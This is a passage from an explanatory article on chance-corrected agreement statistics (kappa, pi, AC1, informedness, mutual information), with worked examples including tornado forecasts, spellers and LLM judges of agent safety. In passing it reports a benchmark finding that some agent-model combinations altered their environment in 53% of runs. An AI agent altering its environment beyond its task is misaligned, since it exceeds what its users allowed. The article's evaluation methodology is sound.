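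Do and colleagues attribute the scores around zero largely to the prevalence paradox, since agents seldom altered their environment or wasted resources. That rarity explains how κ can be so low despite 98% agreement. But the negative κ also means that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the people flagged no violations in common. At 98% agreement, they disagreed on four of the 200 runs, and if they had both flagged even one violation, κ would have been above 0.3.

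The same reasoning applies to Gemini-3-Flash, which became the benchmark's main judge. For altered environments, 92.5% agreement and a κ of −0.01 are both possible only if one side, either the judge or the people, flagged 14 runs and the other flagged a single different run. This matters because the benchmark reports frequencies, and one of its main findings is that a certain combination of agent and model altered its environment in 53% of runs on one type of task. The comparison with people is no evidence that the judge can recognise this violation, and the two sides differed fourteenfold on how common it was.

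With so few flagged runs, κ is extremely unstable, so it doesn't show that the judges are incapable of spotting these violations either. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also flagged just one run that only the people flagged, its κ would have risen from −0.01 to about 0.39. Evaluators who want to know whether a judge can detect a rare violation need a sample that contains more examples of it.

The paradox also can't explain the first column. All three judges saw the same runs and were compared with the same human verdicts, but one judge's κ was 0.85 while the other two had values near zero. Do and colleagues describe the agreement on this question as strong, but the percentages hide a failure that κ shows. For two of the judges, 85% agreement was about what shuffling their verdicts would have produced.

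Human raters can produce the same pattern. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) asked two tax-law experts to rate summaries of Italian court decisions written by a language model. When the experts scored the form of 28 summaries out of five, they gave the same score 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point. Even a weighted κ, which gives partial credit for near misses, was −0.11. Nearly all the scores were 4 or 5, so there was little variation for the experts to agree on. On another question, both gave a 5 every time, so p_e was 1 and κ was undefined because its formula became zero divided by zero.

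### Other ways to estimate chance from the labels

Several related measures keep the general formula but use the label frequencies differently. William Scott's pi (π), from 1955, averages the two raters' shares for each label and calculates chance agreement as if both guessed from this pooled distribution. Krippendorff's alpha (α) does the same with a small adjustment for sample size, and also works with missing ratings and partial disagreements.

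Gwet proposed another measure, AC1, as a more stable alternative after studying the paradoxes of π and κ. As Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, defines it, its expected agreement is

p_e = [m₁(1 − m₁) + m₂(1 − m₂) + … + m_K(1 − m_K)] / (K − 1)

where m_k is the average of the two raters' shares for label k. The idea is that raters guess evenly among the categories but only on some of the items. The formula estimates how many from how evenly the labels are spread. If nearly all labels are the same, it assumes there was almost no guessing.

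The customer messages show how much depends on this choice. The last column is for a classifier that always answers "other".

| Measure | How the guesser picks a label | p_e at 82% accuracy | Score at 82% accuracy | Score for always "other" (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | Evenly among all 50 | 2.0% | 0.816 | 0.796 |
| κ | From the classifier's own shares | 72.0% | 0.356 | 0 |
| π | From the average of true and predicted shares | 72.3% | 0.350 | −0.054 |
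| α | As for π, adjusted for sample size | 72.3% | 0.351 | −0.053 |
| AC1 | Evenly, but on few items when one label dominates | 0.6% | 0.819 | 0.799 |

For the classifier with some skill, κ, π and α are close. Artstein and Poesio show that π cannot exceed κ and that the two are equal when both raters use the labels at the same rates. They recommend π or α for testing whether labelling instructions give reproducible results, because any competent person might apply those instructions and the habits of two particular raters shouldn't matter. This reasoning doesn't hold when there is an answer key. Averaging the true frequencies with the classifier's combines correct frequencies with ones distorted by its errors, so a constant answer scores below zero. The constant classifier from the first section would get π = −0.18, although it is no worse than uninformative.

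AC1 avoids the prevalence paradox, but for a classifier with dozens of categories it does so by barely correcting for chance. Its p_e can't exceed 1/K, so AC1 always lies between S and raw accuracy, which are almost the same with 50 categories. A classifier that always answers "other" scores 0.799, because the formula's estimate of guessing is low when answers are concentrated in one category. Vach and Gerke (2023) compared the basic properties of AC1 and κ and concluded that AC1 is not a substitute for κ.

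In 1993 Byrt, Bishop and Carlin introduced a "prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa" to remove the paradoxes. An earlier edition of *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* points out that this measure is identical to S. Like S, it therefore rewards a classifier that always answers "other" when most of the test set has that label.

Piccioli and colleagues chose AC2, a weighted version of AC1, as their main statistic because κ drops sharply when one score dominates. AC2 is a reasonable choice for measuring whether the two experts gave similar scores, which they did. But the sample contained almost no weak summaries, so neither AC2 nor any other statistic could show that the experts would recognise the same weak summaries.

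Readers also need to check which measure a report means by "kappa". In 1971 Joseph Fleiss extended Scott's π to more than two raters but called the result kappa, so "Fleiss' kappa" for two raters is Scott's π. Artstein and Poesio trace how the name spread through computational linguistics.

### "Slight", "moderate" and the number of categories

Many reports translate κ into words with a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. They called values up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. They offered no evidence for these limits, and the scale takes no account of how many categories there are. On a balanced test set, the top of each band corresponds to very different results:

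| Band | Highest κ | Accuracy with 2 categories | Accuracy with 50 categories | Chance ratio with 50 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 0.20 | 60% | 21.6% | 10.8 |
| Fair | 0.40 | 70% | 41.2% | 20.6 |
| Moderate | 0.60 | 80% | 60.8% | 30.4 |
| Substantial | 0.80 | 90% | 80.4% | 40.2 |

With 50 categories, a classifier can therefore be ten times as accurate as uniform guessing and still rate as "slight". The even-error classifier, at five times chance, and the group-only classifier, at ten times, both get this rating. Yang and Duan's brain-recording system from the first section would too, since its average accuracy of 12.30% over 50 words corresponds to κ = 0.105 on a balanced test set. But for a system that works from magnetic fields outside the skull, the first thing to establish is whether it picks up any information about the word at all.

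"Slight" fairly describes how close these systems come to perfect labelling, but it is misleading if readers take it to mean that the systems are only slightly better than chance, or that the evidence that they are better is weak. Cohen was thinking of human raters when he wrote that knowing that κ is above chance "is trivial", since psychologists expect far more from their measurements. For a new and difficult classification task, showing that κ is above chance may be the main result.

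Adding categories can also move κ into a higher band even when the labelers are no more accurate. Suppose two people each label 85% of items correctly, their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong categories, and all categories are equally common. With two categories their κ is 0.49, which counts as moderate. With 50 it is 0.72, which counts as substantial, because the agreement expected by chance falls from 50% to 2%.

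Other fields have set stricter thresholds. Computational linguists mostly follow Krippendorff in treating values above 0.8 as reliable and those between 0.67 and 0.8 as good enough for tentative conclusions, although he later called 0.8 "a pretty low standard". Artstein and Poesio cite a scheme with 42 labels for the function of utterances in telephone conversations, on which human labellers reached 0.80, so a large label set doesn't rule out that level. They still describe the choice of an adequate level as "little more than a black art". For a classifier with dozens of categories, it is more informative to give κ as a number, along with the accuracy, the number of categories and the share of the largest one, than to describe it with an adjective.

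## Informedness and balanced accuracy

In 1884, 76 years before Cohen published kappa, American scientists were debating how to remove lucky guesses from a score. One of the measures they proposed is now called informedness or Youden's J. J stays the same when positive items become rarer, whereas κ fell from 0.80 to 0.14 for the same test in the previous section.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

In the spring of 1884, John Park Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, issued forecasts for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Each one said whether conditions favoured tornadoes over the next eight or sixteen hours. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the results:

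| | Forecast: tornado | Forecast: no tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 28 | 23 | 51 |
| No tornado | 72 | 2,680 | 2,752 |
| Total | 100 | 2,703 | 2,803 |

Finley reported the percentage of correct forecasts, which comes to 96.6% overall. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time.

That November the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed subtracting the false alarm rate from the detection rate. Finley correctly forecast 28 of the 51 tornadoes (54.9%) and raised a false alarm on 72 of the 2,752 occasions without one (2.6%), so his score on Peirce's measure is 0.523. Someone who never forecasts a tornado detects none and raises no false alarms, and so scores zero.

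In 1888 the mathematician M. H. Doolittle tried correcting Finley's accuracy for chance directly. Shuffled forecasts would have been right 94.7% of the time, which leaves a corrected score of 0.355. His formula is the same as two-category κ, but he thought Finley's mistake was to average two such different kinds of forecast, and that correcting the average for chance "merely renders [its] worthlessness less apparent".

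Peirce's measure has had several inventors since. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, identify it with the index that W. J. Youden proposed for medical tests in 1950:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Sensitivity is the recall of the positive category, and specificity is the recall of the negative one. In 2003, Powers derived a measure for any number of categories and called it informedness. *Evaluation* (Powers, 2020), first published in a journal in 2011, develops the theory.

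With two categories, balanced accuracy (the unweighted average of the recalls) equals (J + 1)/2, so it carries the same information as J. Finley's balanced accuracy was 76.1%. Equivalently, J is the general chance correction applied to balanced accuracy instead of accuracy, with a chance level of 50%.

### Knowing or guessing

Peirce got to the formula by imagining two forecasters. One is infallible and makes a share J of the forecasts. The other knows nothing and makes the rest, saying "tornado" with some fixed probability g whatever the weather. Together they detect

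J + (1 − J)g

of the tornadoes, because the infallible one never misses and the ignorant one sometimes gets lucky. Their false alarms all come from the ignorant one, at a rate of (1 − J)g. Subtracting the second rate from the first leaves J. For Finley's table, J is 0.523 and g is 0.055. An infallible forecaster who made just over half the forecasts, helped by someone who said "tornado" at random one time in eighteen, would on average have produced the same record.

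Powers interprets informedness in the same way, as the probability that a decision is informed rather than guessed. This interpretation doesn't establish how a classifier works. For any two-category table in which J isn't negative, some pair of values for J and g reproduces the table exactly, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the classifier knows some answers and guesses the others. Finley looked at weather maps and judged how dangerous the conditions were, so he presumably neither knew the answers nor guessed them.

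The model is still useful for comparing measures, because we can set the informed share ourselves and see which measures find it. Suppose a classifier with K categories knows the label for a share J of the items in every category. On the rest it guesses, naming category k with probability g_k. Two sums are enough to describe what happens:

s = p₁² + p₂² + … + p_K²

t = p₁g₁ + p₂g₂ + … + p_Kg_K

Here s is the accuracy of someone who guesses in proportion to the prevalences, and t is the accuracy of this classifier's own guesses. Overall accuracy is then J + (1 − J)t. The expected agreement for κ is Js + (1 − J)t, since the known labels have the same frequencies as the true ones. Putting both into the formula for κ gives

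κ = J(1 − s) / (1 − Js − (1 − J)t)

If the guesses follow the prevalences, t equals s and κ equals J. κ is too low if the guesses are less successful than that and too high if they are more successful. The uniform correction S equals J when t = 1/K, which holds if the guesses are spread evenly across the categories or the test set is balanced.

In *The Problem with Kappa*, Powers gives an example in which 80% of the items belong to one category and 20% to the other, and 15% of the decisions are informed. The first and third rows below are his, and the other two follow from the formulas.

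| Guesses (common/rare) | Accuracy | S | κ | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20, like the items | 72.8% | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 50/50 | 57.5% | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 20/80, the wrong way round | 42.2% | −0.16 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 100/0 | 83.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

The classifier has the same informedness in every row, but its accuracy nearly doubles between the third row and the last, and κ almost triples. Scott's π is even lower than κ in the third row, at −0.17, although the classifier is better than chance.

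A classifier can easily end up guessing rare categories more often than common ones when developers train it on artificially balanced data, or on data from one place, and then use it where the mix of categories is different.

With dozens of categories, κ is usually much closer to J. Suppose there are 50 categories with frequencies like those of words, so that s is 8.0%, and a classifier recognizes 15% of the items and guesses evenly among the categories for the rest. Its J is 0.15 and its κ is 0.142. The gap widens again when one category dominates. On the customer messages from the previous section, 80% of which are "other", the same classifier has a κ of 0.061. The size of the largest category therefore matters more here than the number of categories, as it did for p_e.

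### What a missed tornado costs

J doesn't depend on prevalence because each error rate is a fraction of its own category. The drawback is that a single error in a small category changes J far more than one in a large category. In Finley's table, a missed tornado lowers J by 1/51 and a false alarm lowers it by 1/2,752, so one miss lowers J as much as about 54 false alarms.

Ebert and Milne think J suits rare disasters because it penalizes misses more than false alarms when events are rare. They compare two equally accurate forecasts with six errors each. The first has one miss and five false alarms, and the second has five misses and one false alarm. J is 0.82 for the first and 0.50 for the second, whereas κ is 0.62 for both. They add that J would be less suitable for events that are severe but very common, because it would then penalize false alarms more than misses.

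I would be wary of even the favourable case, some readers may feel, and a variation on Finley shows why.

A forecaster who issued 1,051 tornado warnings and predicted all 51 tornadoes would have been wrong in 95% of those warnings. The forecaster's J would be 0.64, higher than Finley's, while κ would be 0.06. Whether predicting 23 more tornadoes than Finley justifies a thousand false alarms depends on how people respond to warnings, which no formula based on prevalence measures.

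Doolittle noticed that Peirce's thought experiment also works backwards. Instead of an infallible prophet, imagine a djinn with the power to make some of the forecasts come true, while the rest of the weather happens at random. The djinn's share is the measure that Powers calls markedness:

markedness = (share of positive answers that are right) + (share of negative answers that are right) − 1

Finley's markedness is 0.280 + 0.991 − 1 = 0.27, and the forecaster with 1,051 warnings gets 0.05. Ebert and Milne reject markedness as a measure of forecasting skill, because forecasters should fit their forecasts to the weather and can't change the weather. That is a good argument about skill, but someone deciding whether to take shelter needs to know how often warnings are right. The test from the previous section, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, has J = 0.80 at every prevalence, but its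 markedness falls from 0.80 when half the items are positive to 0.08 when 1% are. The geometric mean of informedness and markedness is the Matthews correlation.

### Three versions for many categories

Peirce wrote that he knew how to extend his measure beyond two alternatives. Doolittle reasonably doubted that any single number would be enough. With two categories and known prevalences, a table has two free rates and the know-or-guess model has two unknowns. With 50 categories, there are 50 × 49 = 2,450 free rates but only 50 unknowns (J and 49 guessing probabilities). Hardly any real table of this size fits the model, so there are several reasonable ways to extend J, and they give different answers.

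The simplest is to rescale balanced accuracy (BA) so that chance becomes zero:

rescaled BA = (BA − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

Any classifier that ignores its input has recalls that add up to 1, whichever labels it prefers, so its balanced accuracy is always 1/K.

Another approach treats each category in turn as the positive one and merges all the others into "the rest". Category k then has its own J:

J_k = recall_k − (share of all other items that received label k) = (recall_k − q_k) / (1 − p_k)

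The plain average of these values is (J₁ + J₂ + … + J_K)/K.

Powers also starts from the J_k but weights them by how often the classifier uses each label:

Powers's informedness = q₁J₁ + q₂J₂ + … + q_KJ_K

The idea comes from betting. Each answer is a bet at fair odds, so a correct answer pays more if the category is rare, and blind guessing earns nothing in the long run. Code that computes this measure is worth checking, because *Evaluation* gives two formulas with different weights. The first is a sum that reduces to the prediction shares used above, but the simplified version right after it uses the prevalences p_k. *The Problem with Kappa* supports the prediction shares, since it says that informedness has to be averaged over predicted labels.

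If a classifier determines the correct label for a share J of the items and guesses the rest, all three versions equal J. The guesses add the same amount to a category's recall as to its false-positive rate, so every J_k equals J and the weighting makes no difference. The versions differ only when the errors have more structure than such guesses produce.

| Classifier | Accuracy | S | κ | Rescaled BA | Average J_k | Powers's version |
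|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph sorter | 60% | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.275 | 0.291 | 0.344 |
| Even-error | 10% | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| Group-only | 20% | 0.184 | 0.184 | 0.184 | 0.184 | 0.184 |
| Constant | 40% | 0.388 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Customer messages | 82% | 0.816 | 0.356 | 0.199 | 0.202 | 0.357 |
| Half the labels | 50% | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.980 |

The constant classifier scores zero on all three because it ignores its input. (For Powers's version this takes a small stretch, because he assumes that a classifier uses every label at least once.)

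On a balanced test set, rescaled balanced accuracy and the average J_k both equal S, and therefore also κ. Rescaled balanced accuracy equals S because balanced accuracy equals accuracy on such a set. For the average J_k, each error is a false positive for one category, and a fraction 1 − 1/K of the items lie outside any given category. The K false-positive rates therefore add up to (1 − A)/(1 − 1/K), and their average is (1 − A)/(K − 1). Subtracting this from the average recall, A, gives the exam formula for S.

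Powers's version can differ from them even there. In the last row, a classifier recognises 25 of 50 equally common categories perfectly and never uses the other 25 labels, spreading those items evenly over the labels it does use. Half its answers are wrong. But the 25 categories it ignores have a weight of zero, and each of the others has J_k = 0.98, so Powers's informedness is also 0.98. It would hardly change if the classifier used each neglected label once or twice. Weighting by prevalence would instead give 0.49. Powers's weighting is a serious drawback for tasks with dozens of categories, where a classifier may well ignore some of them. Readers cannot interpret a reported "informedness" without knowing which version was used.

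In the customer message example, the classifier finds 97.5% of the "other" messages but only 20% of each specific complaint. Balanced accuracy gives "other" a weight of 1/50, so the rescaled score of 0.199 almost entirely reflects the complaints. Powers's version gives "other" 90% of the weight, because the classifier uses that label 90% of the time, and its value is close to κ. The 0.199 is more useful to someone who bought the system to sort complaints. If the buyer only wants to keep irrelevant messages out of the complaints department, J_k for "other", which is 0.375, matters more.

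### Do J and balanced accuracy always rank classifiers alike?

With two categories they must, since each is a rescaling of the other. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, state that this carries over to the average J_k with n categories:

BA = ((n − 1)/n) × (average J_k) + 1/n

The photograph sorter is a counterexample. Its average J_k of 0.291 would imply a balanced accuracy of 52.7%, but its actual balanced accuracy, the average of its recalls of 80%, 50% and 25%, is 51.7%.

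The formula holds for two categories and for balanced test sets. It fails elsewhere because, with three or more categories, each one is scored against a mixture of the others. For example, if the classifier mistakes cats for foxes more often than it mistakes dogs for foxes, the false-positive rate for foxes depends on how many of the other animals are cats and how many are dogs. The average J_k therefore depends on prevalence, which J was meant to avoid.

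It can even reverse a ranking. Suppose one category holds 90% of the items and two small ones hold 5% each:

| Classifier | Its only mistake | BA | Average J_k |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Puts 30% of the large category in the first small one | 0.900 | 0.805 |
| Y | Puts 35% of the second small category in the first | 0.883 | 0.877 |

X has a higher balanced accuracy than Y but a lower average J_k. If all three categories were equally common, X's average J_k would rise to 0.850, even though X would classify items in each category exactly as before.

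The mistake matters less with dozens of categories. If there are 50 categories and none holds more than half of the items, the false-positive rates average at most 4%, so the average J_k is at most four percentage points below balanced accuracy. Rescaled balanced accuracy is at most two points below balanced accuracy for any classifier at or above chance. In the customer messages, one category holds far more than half of the items, but the two scores differ by only 0.003. Rescaled balanced accuracy is still the better choice because it depends only on the recalls and is easier to calculate.

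### Categories with a handful of items

Balanced accuracy has its own weakness when there are many categories, because some tend to be tiny and each counts as much as a large one. Suppose a test set of 1,000 items has ten categories with 92 items each and forty with two each. The forty small categories hold 8% of the items but have 80% of the weight in balanced accuracy. One more right answer raises balanced accuracy by 1 percentage point in a small category and by 0.02 points in a large one, while it raises accuracy by 0.1 points in either.

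This makes the average unstable. If the classifier's true recall is 50% in every category, the standard error (the typical size of the random error) is 1.6 percentage points for accuracy and 4.5 for balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy measured on these 1,000 items is about as uncertain as ordinary accuracy measured on 124. Wrong labels in the answer key can also distort the average. If one of the two items in a category is mislabelled, a perfect classifier gets only 50% recall in that category.

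Collot and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that evaluators with many rare categories might weight them differently. Reweighting reduces the noise but brings back some dependence on prevalence or on the evaluator's choice of weights. Collecting more items for the rare categories is the only remedy that avoids this. Recall is undefined for a category with no items, so it must be left out of the average, and K should be the number of categories that remain.

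The score does not show this instability, so a report that uses balanced accuracy with dozens of categories should include the number of items in the smallest categories.

### Choosing an LLM judge

AI developers often want to know how frequently each of several models does something, such as breaking a safety rule, and they use an LLM judge to label the responses. These judges make mistakes, and Collot and colleagues, most of them at Meta, recommend using balanced accuracy to choose among candidate judges.

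Let x be the true share of a model's responses that break the rule. A judge flags some of those, plus some innocent responses, so the share it reports is

y = sensitivity × x + (false-positive rate) × (1 − x)

If two models differ by Δx in their true rates, the judge reports a difference of

Δy = (sensitivity − false-positive rate) × Δx = J × Δx

If a judge has J = 0.6, a true gap of 10 percentage points between two models becomes a measured gap of 6. This interpretation of J doesn't assume that the judge either knows the answer or guesses, but it does assume that the judge has the same error rates for every model. Collot and colleagues note that judges sometimes favour responses from models related to themselves.

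They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. In each round, the judges ranked five models whose true violation rates lay between 1% and 50%, and the scores used to choose a judge came from a separate set of labelled examples. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy ranked the models best in 75.2% of the rounds, compared with 67.5% for the judge with the highest accuracy. Two versions of the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of positive answers that are right, reached 61.7% and 70.7%.

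The main text and appendix describe the same results inconsistently. The main text gives 200 responses per model and 800 labelled examples, while the appendix gives 2,000 of each. The main text also gives the extra ranking error from using accuracy or F1 as 30–50%, but in the appendix accuracy's error is about double, at 0.067 against 0.033. The choice of judges is a bigger concern, because the simulation drew sensitivity and false-positive rate independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, which made half of all judges worse than chance. Few developers choose among judges like that, and the simulation provides little evidence about a choice between two decent ones.

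For that, Collot and colleagues give two pairs from their own work, each tested on 1,000 examples. Violations made up 8.3% of the examples for the first pair, and the positive category made up 20% for the second. They don't report κ, but it can be calculated from their figures.

| Judge | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Accuracy | J | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, A | 75.9% | 14.5% | 84.7% | 0.61 | 0.38 |
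| First pair, B | 56.6% | 7.5% | 89.5% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Second pair, A | 25.0% | 2.5% | 83.0% | 0.225 | 0.30 |
| Second pair, B | 20.0% | 0% | 84.0% | 0.200 | 0.29 |

In the first pair, κ and accuracy are higher for judge B, while J is higher for judge A. Judge A finds 16 more violations but raises 64 more false alarms, and κ weights false alarms more heavily than J does. In the second pair, κ ranks the judges in the same order as J.

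Collot and colleagues, who regard correcting for chance as irrelevant when the true labels are known, conclude that judge A is the right choice both times, but their equation doesn't quite establish this. J determines how large a difference the judge reports, but detecting that difference also depends on the random noise in the reported rates, and a judge that flags fewer responses produces less noise.

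For two models with true violation rates of 20% and 30%, judge A in the second pair would report 7.0% and 9.25% on average, and judge B would report 4.0% and 6.0%. Judge A needs about 24% more responses to show the difference with the same confidence, even though its gap is slightly wider, because rates near 8% fluctuate more than rates near 5%. Judge B needs fewer responses for any two models with true rates up to 50%. In the first pair, the two judges would need almost the same number of responses to separate models with true rates of 5% and 10%. Judge A needs fewer when violations are more common than that, and judge B needs fewer when they are rarer.

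J is a sensible first criterion for choosing a judge, and clearly better than accuracy when the labelled examples are unbalanced. When two judges have similar J, or the behaviour is rare, the longer calculation with both error rates is worth doing.

With more than two categories, a judge shrinks all differences between models by the same factor only if it fits the know-or-guess model. Suppose the group-only classifier served as a judge that sorts responses into 50 kinds of failure. Because it always picks the right group, differences between models in how often their failures fall in each of the ten groups would appear at full size. Differences within a group would disappear completely. Its J is 0.184 on all three definitions, which would wrongly imply that every difference shrinks by more than four-fifths.

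## Measures that count which errors were made

Accuracy, S and κ give no credit for a wrong label, however close it is to the right one. This loses no information when there are two categories, because each item has only one possible wrong label. With 50 categories each item has 49, and some are much less serious mistakes than others. The group-only classifier always picks a category from the right group of five, but its κ would still be 0.184 if it spread its errors evenly over all the wrong categories.

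### How finely the categories are cut

As with S, scoring the same answers by group raises κ to 1. Using finer categories lowers κ. If each of the ten groups contains m equally common categories instead of five, the classifier is right one time in m, and κ = 9/(10m − 1).

| Categories per group | Categories in all | Accuracy | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 50% | 0.474 |
| 5 | 50 | 20% | 0.184 |
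| 10 | 100 | 10% | 0.091 |

In every row, the classifier identifies the correct group but can't distinguish the categories within it. κ corrects for the number of categories only in that guessing always scores zero. It doesn't make a score on a fine list of categories comparable with a score on a coarse one.

Merging raises κ only if it joins categories that the classifier confuses. If we instead merged the 50 categories into ten sets of five, with each member of a set taken from a different group, accuracy would stay at 20%, chance accuracy would rise to 10%, and κ would be 0.11. So the same answers, scored with ten equally common categories, can get a κ of 0.11 or 1, depending on which categories are merged.

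When categories fall into natural groups, the simplest remedy is to report scores for both the groups and the individual categories. Desai and colleagues, for example, scored predictions of the company behind a text separately from predictions of the exact model.

### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much a classifier's answer reduces uncertainty about the true category. It is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one of 50 equally common categories takes log₂(50) = 5.64 bits. The group-only classifier cuts the possibilities from 50 to five, a tenfold reduction, so each answer conveys log₂(10) = 3.32 bits.

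The general calculation uses every cell of the confusion matrix. Let s_ij be the share of items that belong to category i and received label j. If we shuffled the answers, that cell would hold a share p_i q_j on average, where p_i is the prevalence and q_j the prediction share. Then

mutual information = the sum over all cells of s_ij × log₂(s_ij / (p_i q_j))

where empty cells count as zero. The group-only classifier fills 250 of the 2,500 cells, with 0.4% of the items in each. Shuffling would put 0.04% in each, so the ratio is 10 in every occupied cell.

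A classifier that always gives the same answer has zero mutual information with the true labels, whatever the prevalences. Merging categories can never raise mutual information, so it can't be used to inflate the score. But mutual information doesn't measure whether the labels are right. If a bug shifts all 50 labels of a perfect classifier by one place, accuracy falls to zero while mutual information stays at 5.64 bits, because anyone who knew about the bug could undo it. Mutual information should therefore be reported alongside accuracy, since a user who doesn't know about the bug gets only wrong answers.

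### The formula for brain-computer interfaces

Researchers who build brain-computer interfaces often report results in bits. A typical device shows a grid of characters that flash in turn, and it detects the brain's response when the character the user wants lights up. Slower selections are usually more accurate, so researchers need a measure that combines speed with accuracy. The usual choice is a formula from Jonathan Wolpaw and colleagues:

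bits per selection = log₂(K) + A log₂(A) + (1 − A) log₂((1 − A)/(K − 1))

*Information Bottleneck as Optimisation Method for SSVEP-Based BCI* explains that this measure is a special case of mutual information. It assumes that all categories are equally common and equally easy to recognise, and that errors are spread evenly over the wrong categories. These assumptions allow it to be calculated from only the accuracy and the number of categories. Dividing the result by the time per selection gives a rate.

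| Classifier | Accuracy | κ | Mutual information (bits) | Formula (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-error | 10% | 0.082 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Group-only | 20% | 0.184 | 3.32 | 0.43 |
| Constant | 40% | 0 | 0 | 1.30 |
| Customer messages | 82% | 0.356 | 0.29 | 3.95 |
| Perfect, but labels shifted | 0% | −0.020 | 5.64 | 0.03 |

*For the customer messages, the calculation spreads errors among the complaints evenly.*

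On a balanced test set, the formula's estimate can be too low but not too high. Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, shows that evenly spread errors convey the least information possible at a given accuracy. The group-only classifier conveys almost eight times as much information as the formula estimates. When the categories are unequal in size, the estimate can be far too high. The formula gives 3.95 bits for the customer message classifier, but even a perfect classifier would convey only 1.84 bits on those messages, because 80% of them are "other".

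Real spellers violate both assumptions. Speier, Arnold and Pouratian (2013), in *Evaluating True BCI Communication Rate through Mutual Information and Language Models*, use error patterns from an earlier experiment in which 41% of wrong selections were next to the intended character and another 45% were elsewhere in its row or column. A wrong letter is therefore a good clue to the intended one. Letters are also not equally common, and the preceding letters make the next one partly predictable.

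For one 36-character speller with 54% accuracy, the standard formula gives 25.2 bits per minute. Using real letter frequencies lowers this to 21.1, and accounting for the two preceding letters lowers it to 12.9. Adding the error pattern raises it to 18.1.

The choice of measure can also change how a device works. Another speller collected brain signals until its confidence in one character reached a threshold. The best threshold averaged 0.86 under the standard formula and 0.49 under Speier and colleagues' full measure. The lower threshold means faster typing with more mistakes, and it raised the rate from 16.05 to 17.05 bits per minute. Speier and colleagues calculated this modest gain with the same measure they had used to choose the threshold.

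### More bits, lower kappa

By the formula, a classifier that is right 40% of the time with 50 categories conveys 1.30 bits per item, and one that is right 90% of the time with two categories conveys 0.53 bits. On balanced test sets, however, κ is higher for the second classifier (0.80) than for the first (0.39).

The reason is that κ measures how far a classifier has come towards a perfect score, and a perfect score conveys 5.64 bits with 50 categories but only 1 bit with two. The two classifiers convey 23% and 53% of those maximums, which ranks them in the same order as κ does. Bits are the better measure of how much a stream of answers could reveal, while κ is closer to what matters to someone who has to act on each answer as it stands.

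Even for communication, the extra bits may be hard to use. Speier and colleagues point out that below 50% accuracy, a user who tries to delete every mistake makes new ones faster than they can remove them. The 40% classifier's 1.30 bits would therefore be useful only with another way of recovering the message, such as software that guesses the intended word from several uncertain letters.

### Two and a half thousand cells

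Mutual information requires an estimate for every cell of the confusion matrix, and a matrix for 50 categories has 2,500 cells. With 1,000 test items, at least 1,500 of those cells must be empty.

The empty cells bias the estimate upwards. If 1,000 items were spread evenly, each cell would hold 0.4 of an item, but an occupied cell must hold at least one. That is at least 2.5 times the expected number, so it looks like a real link between a category and a label. A classifier that guesses evenly among 50 equally common categories conveys nothing, but with 1,000 items it would appear to convey about 1.6 bits per item. With 10,000 items it would still appear to convey about 0.18 bits, more than the even-error classifier's true value of 0.12.

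For large test sets of N items in K categories, the bias is roughly (K − 1)²/(1.39 × N) bits, so it grows roughly with the square of the number of categories. With two categories and 1,000 items, it is less than a thousandth of a bit.

Thompson, Blain-Moraes and Huggins (2013), in *Performance assessment in brain-computer interface-based augmentative and alternative communication*, describe how severe the shortage of data can be. They reviewed 72 articles on devices for communication. Studies of grid spellers had an average of 36 characters to choose from, which makes 1,296 cells, but measured performance from an average of only 30 selections. Thompson and colleagues recommend mutual information when some characters or answers are much more common than others, provided there are enough data, and the standard formula in other situations. With few selections, they argue, estimating a separate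 accuracy for every character can cause more error than assuming that all are equal. (Their formula for "Cohen's kappa" is in fact S, since it sets chance at 1/K.)

An evaluator with a few thousand items can instead shuffle the answers many times and recalculate the information each time. The average shows how much information appears by chance, and subtracting it from the original score removes most of the bias when the true information is small. Scoring by group also reduces the bias. Ten groups need only 100 cells, and the bias with 1,000 items falls to about 0.06 bits.

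### Partial credit

Weighted kappa, which Cohen introduced in 1968, lets the evaluator decide how much each kind of mistake matters. Every pair of true and predicted categories gets a credit between 0 and 1, with 1 for the right label. If A_w is the average credit the classifier earns and p_w is the average it would earn after shuffling, then

κ_w = (A_w − p_w) / (1 − p_w)

Suppose we give half credit for a wrong category in the right group. The group-only classifier is exactly right on 20% of the items and earns half credit on the other 80%, so A_w = 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. Shuffled answers would be exactly right 2% of the time and earn half credit 8% of the time, so p_w = 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.06. This gives κ_w = 0.54/0.94 = 0.574.

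The even-error classifier still scores 0.082, because its errors fall in the right group no more often than evenly spread guesses would. Partial credit therefore raises a score only when near misses occur more often than they would by guessing.

The score depends heavily on the amount of partial credit. The group-only classifier would score 0.375 with a credit of a quarter instead of a half, and 0.783 with three quarters. An evaluator who chooses the credit after seeing the answers can get any score between 0.184 and 1 for this classifier, so evaluators should fix the credit beforehand and report it with the score.

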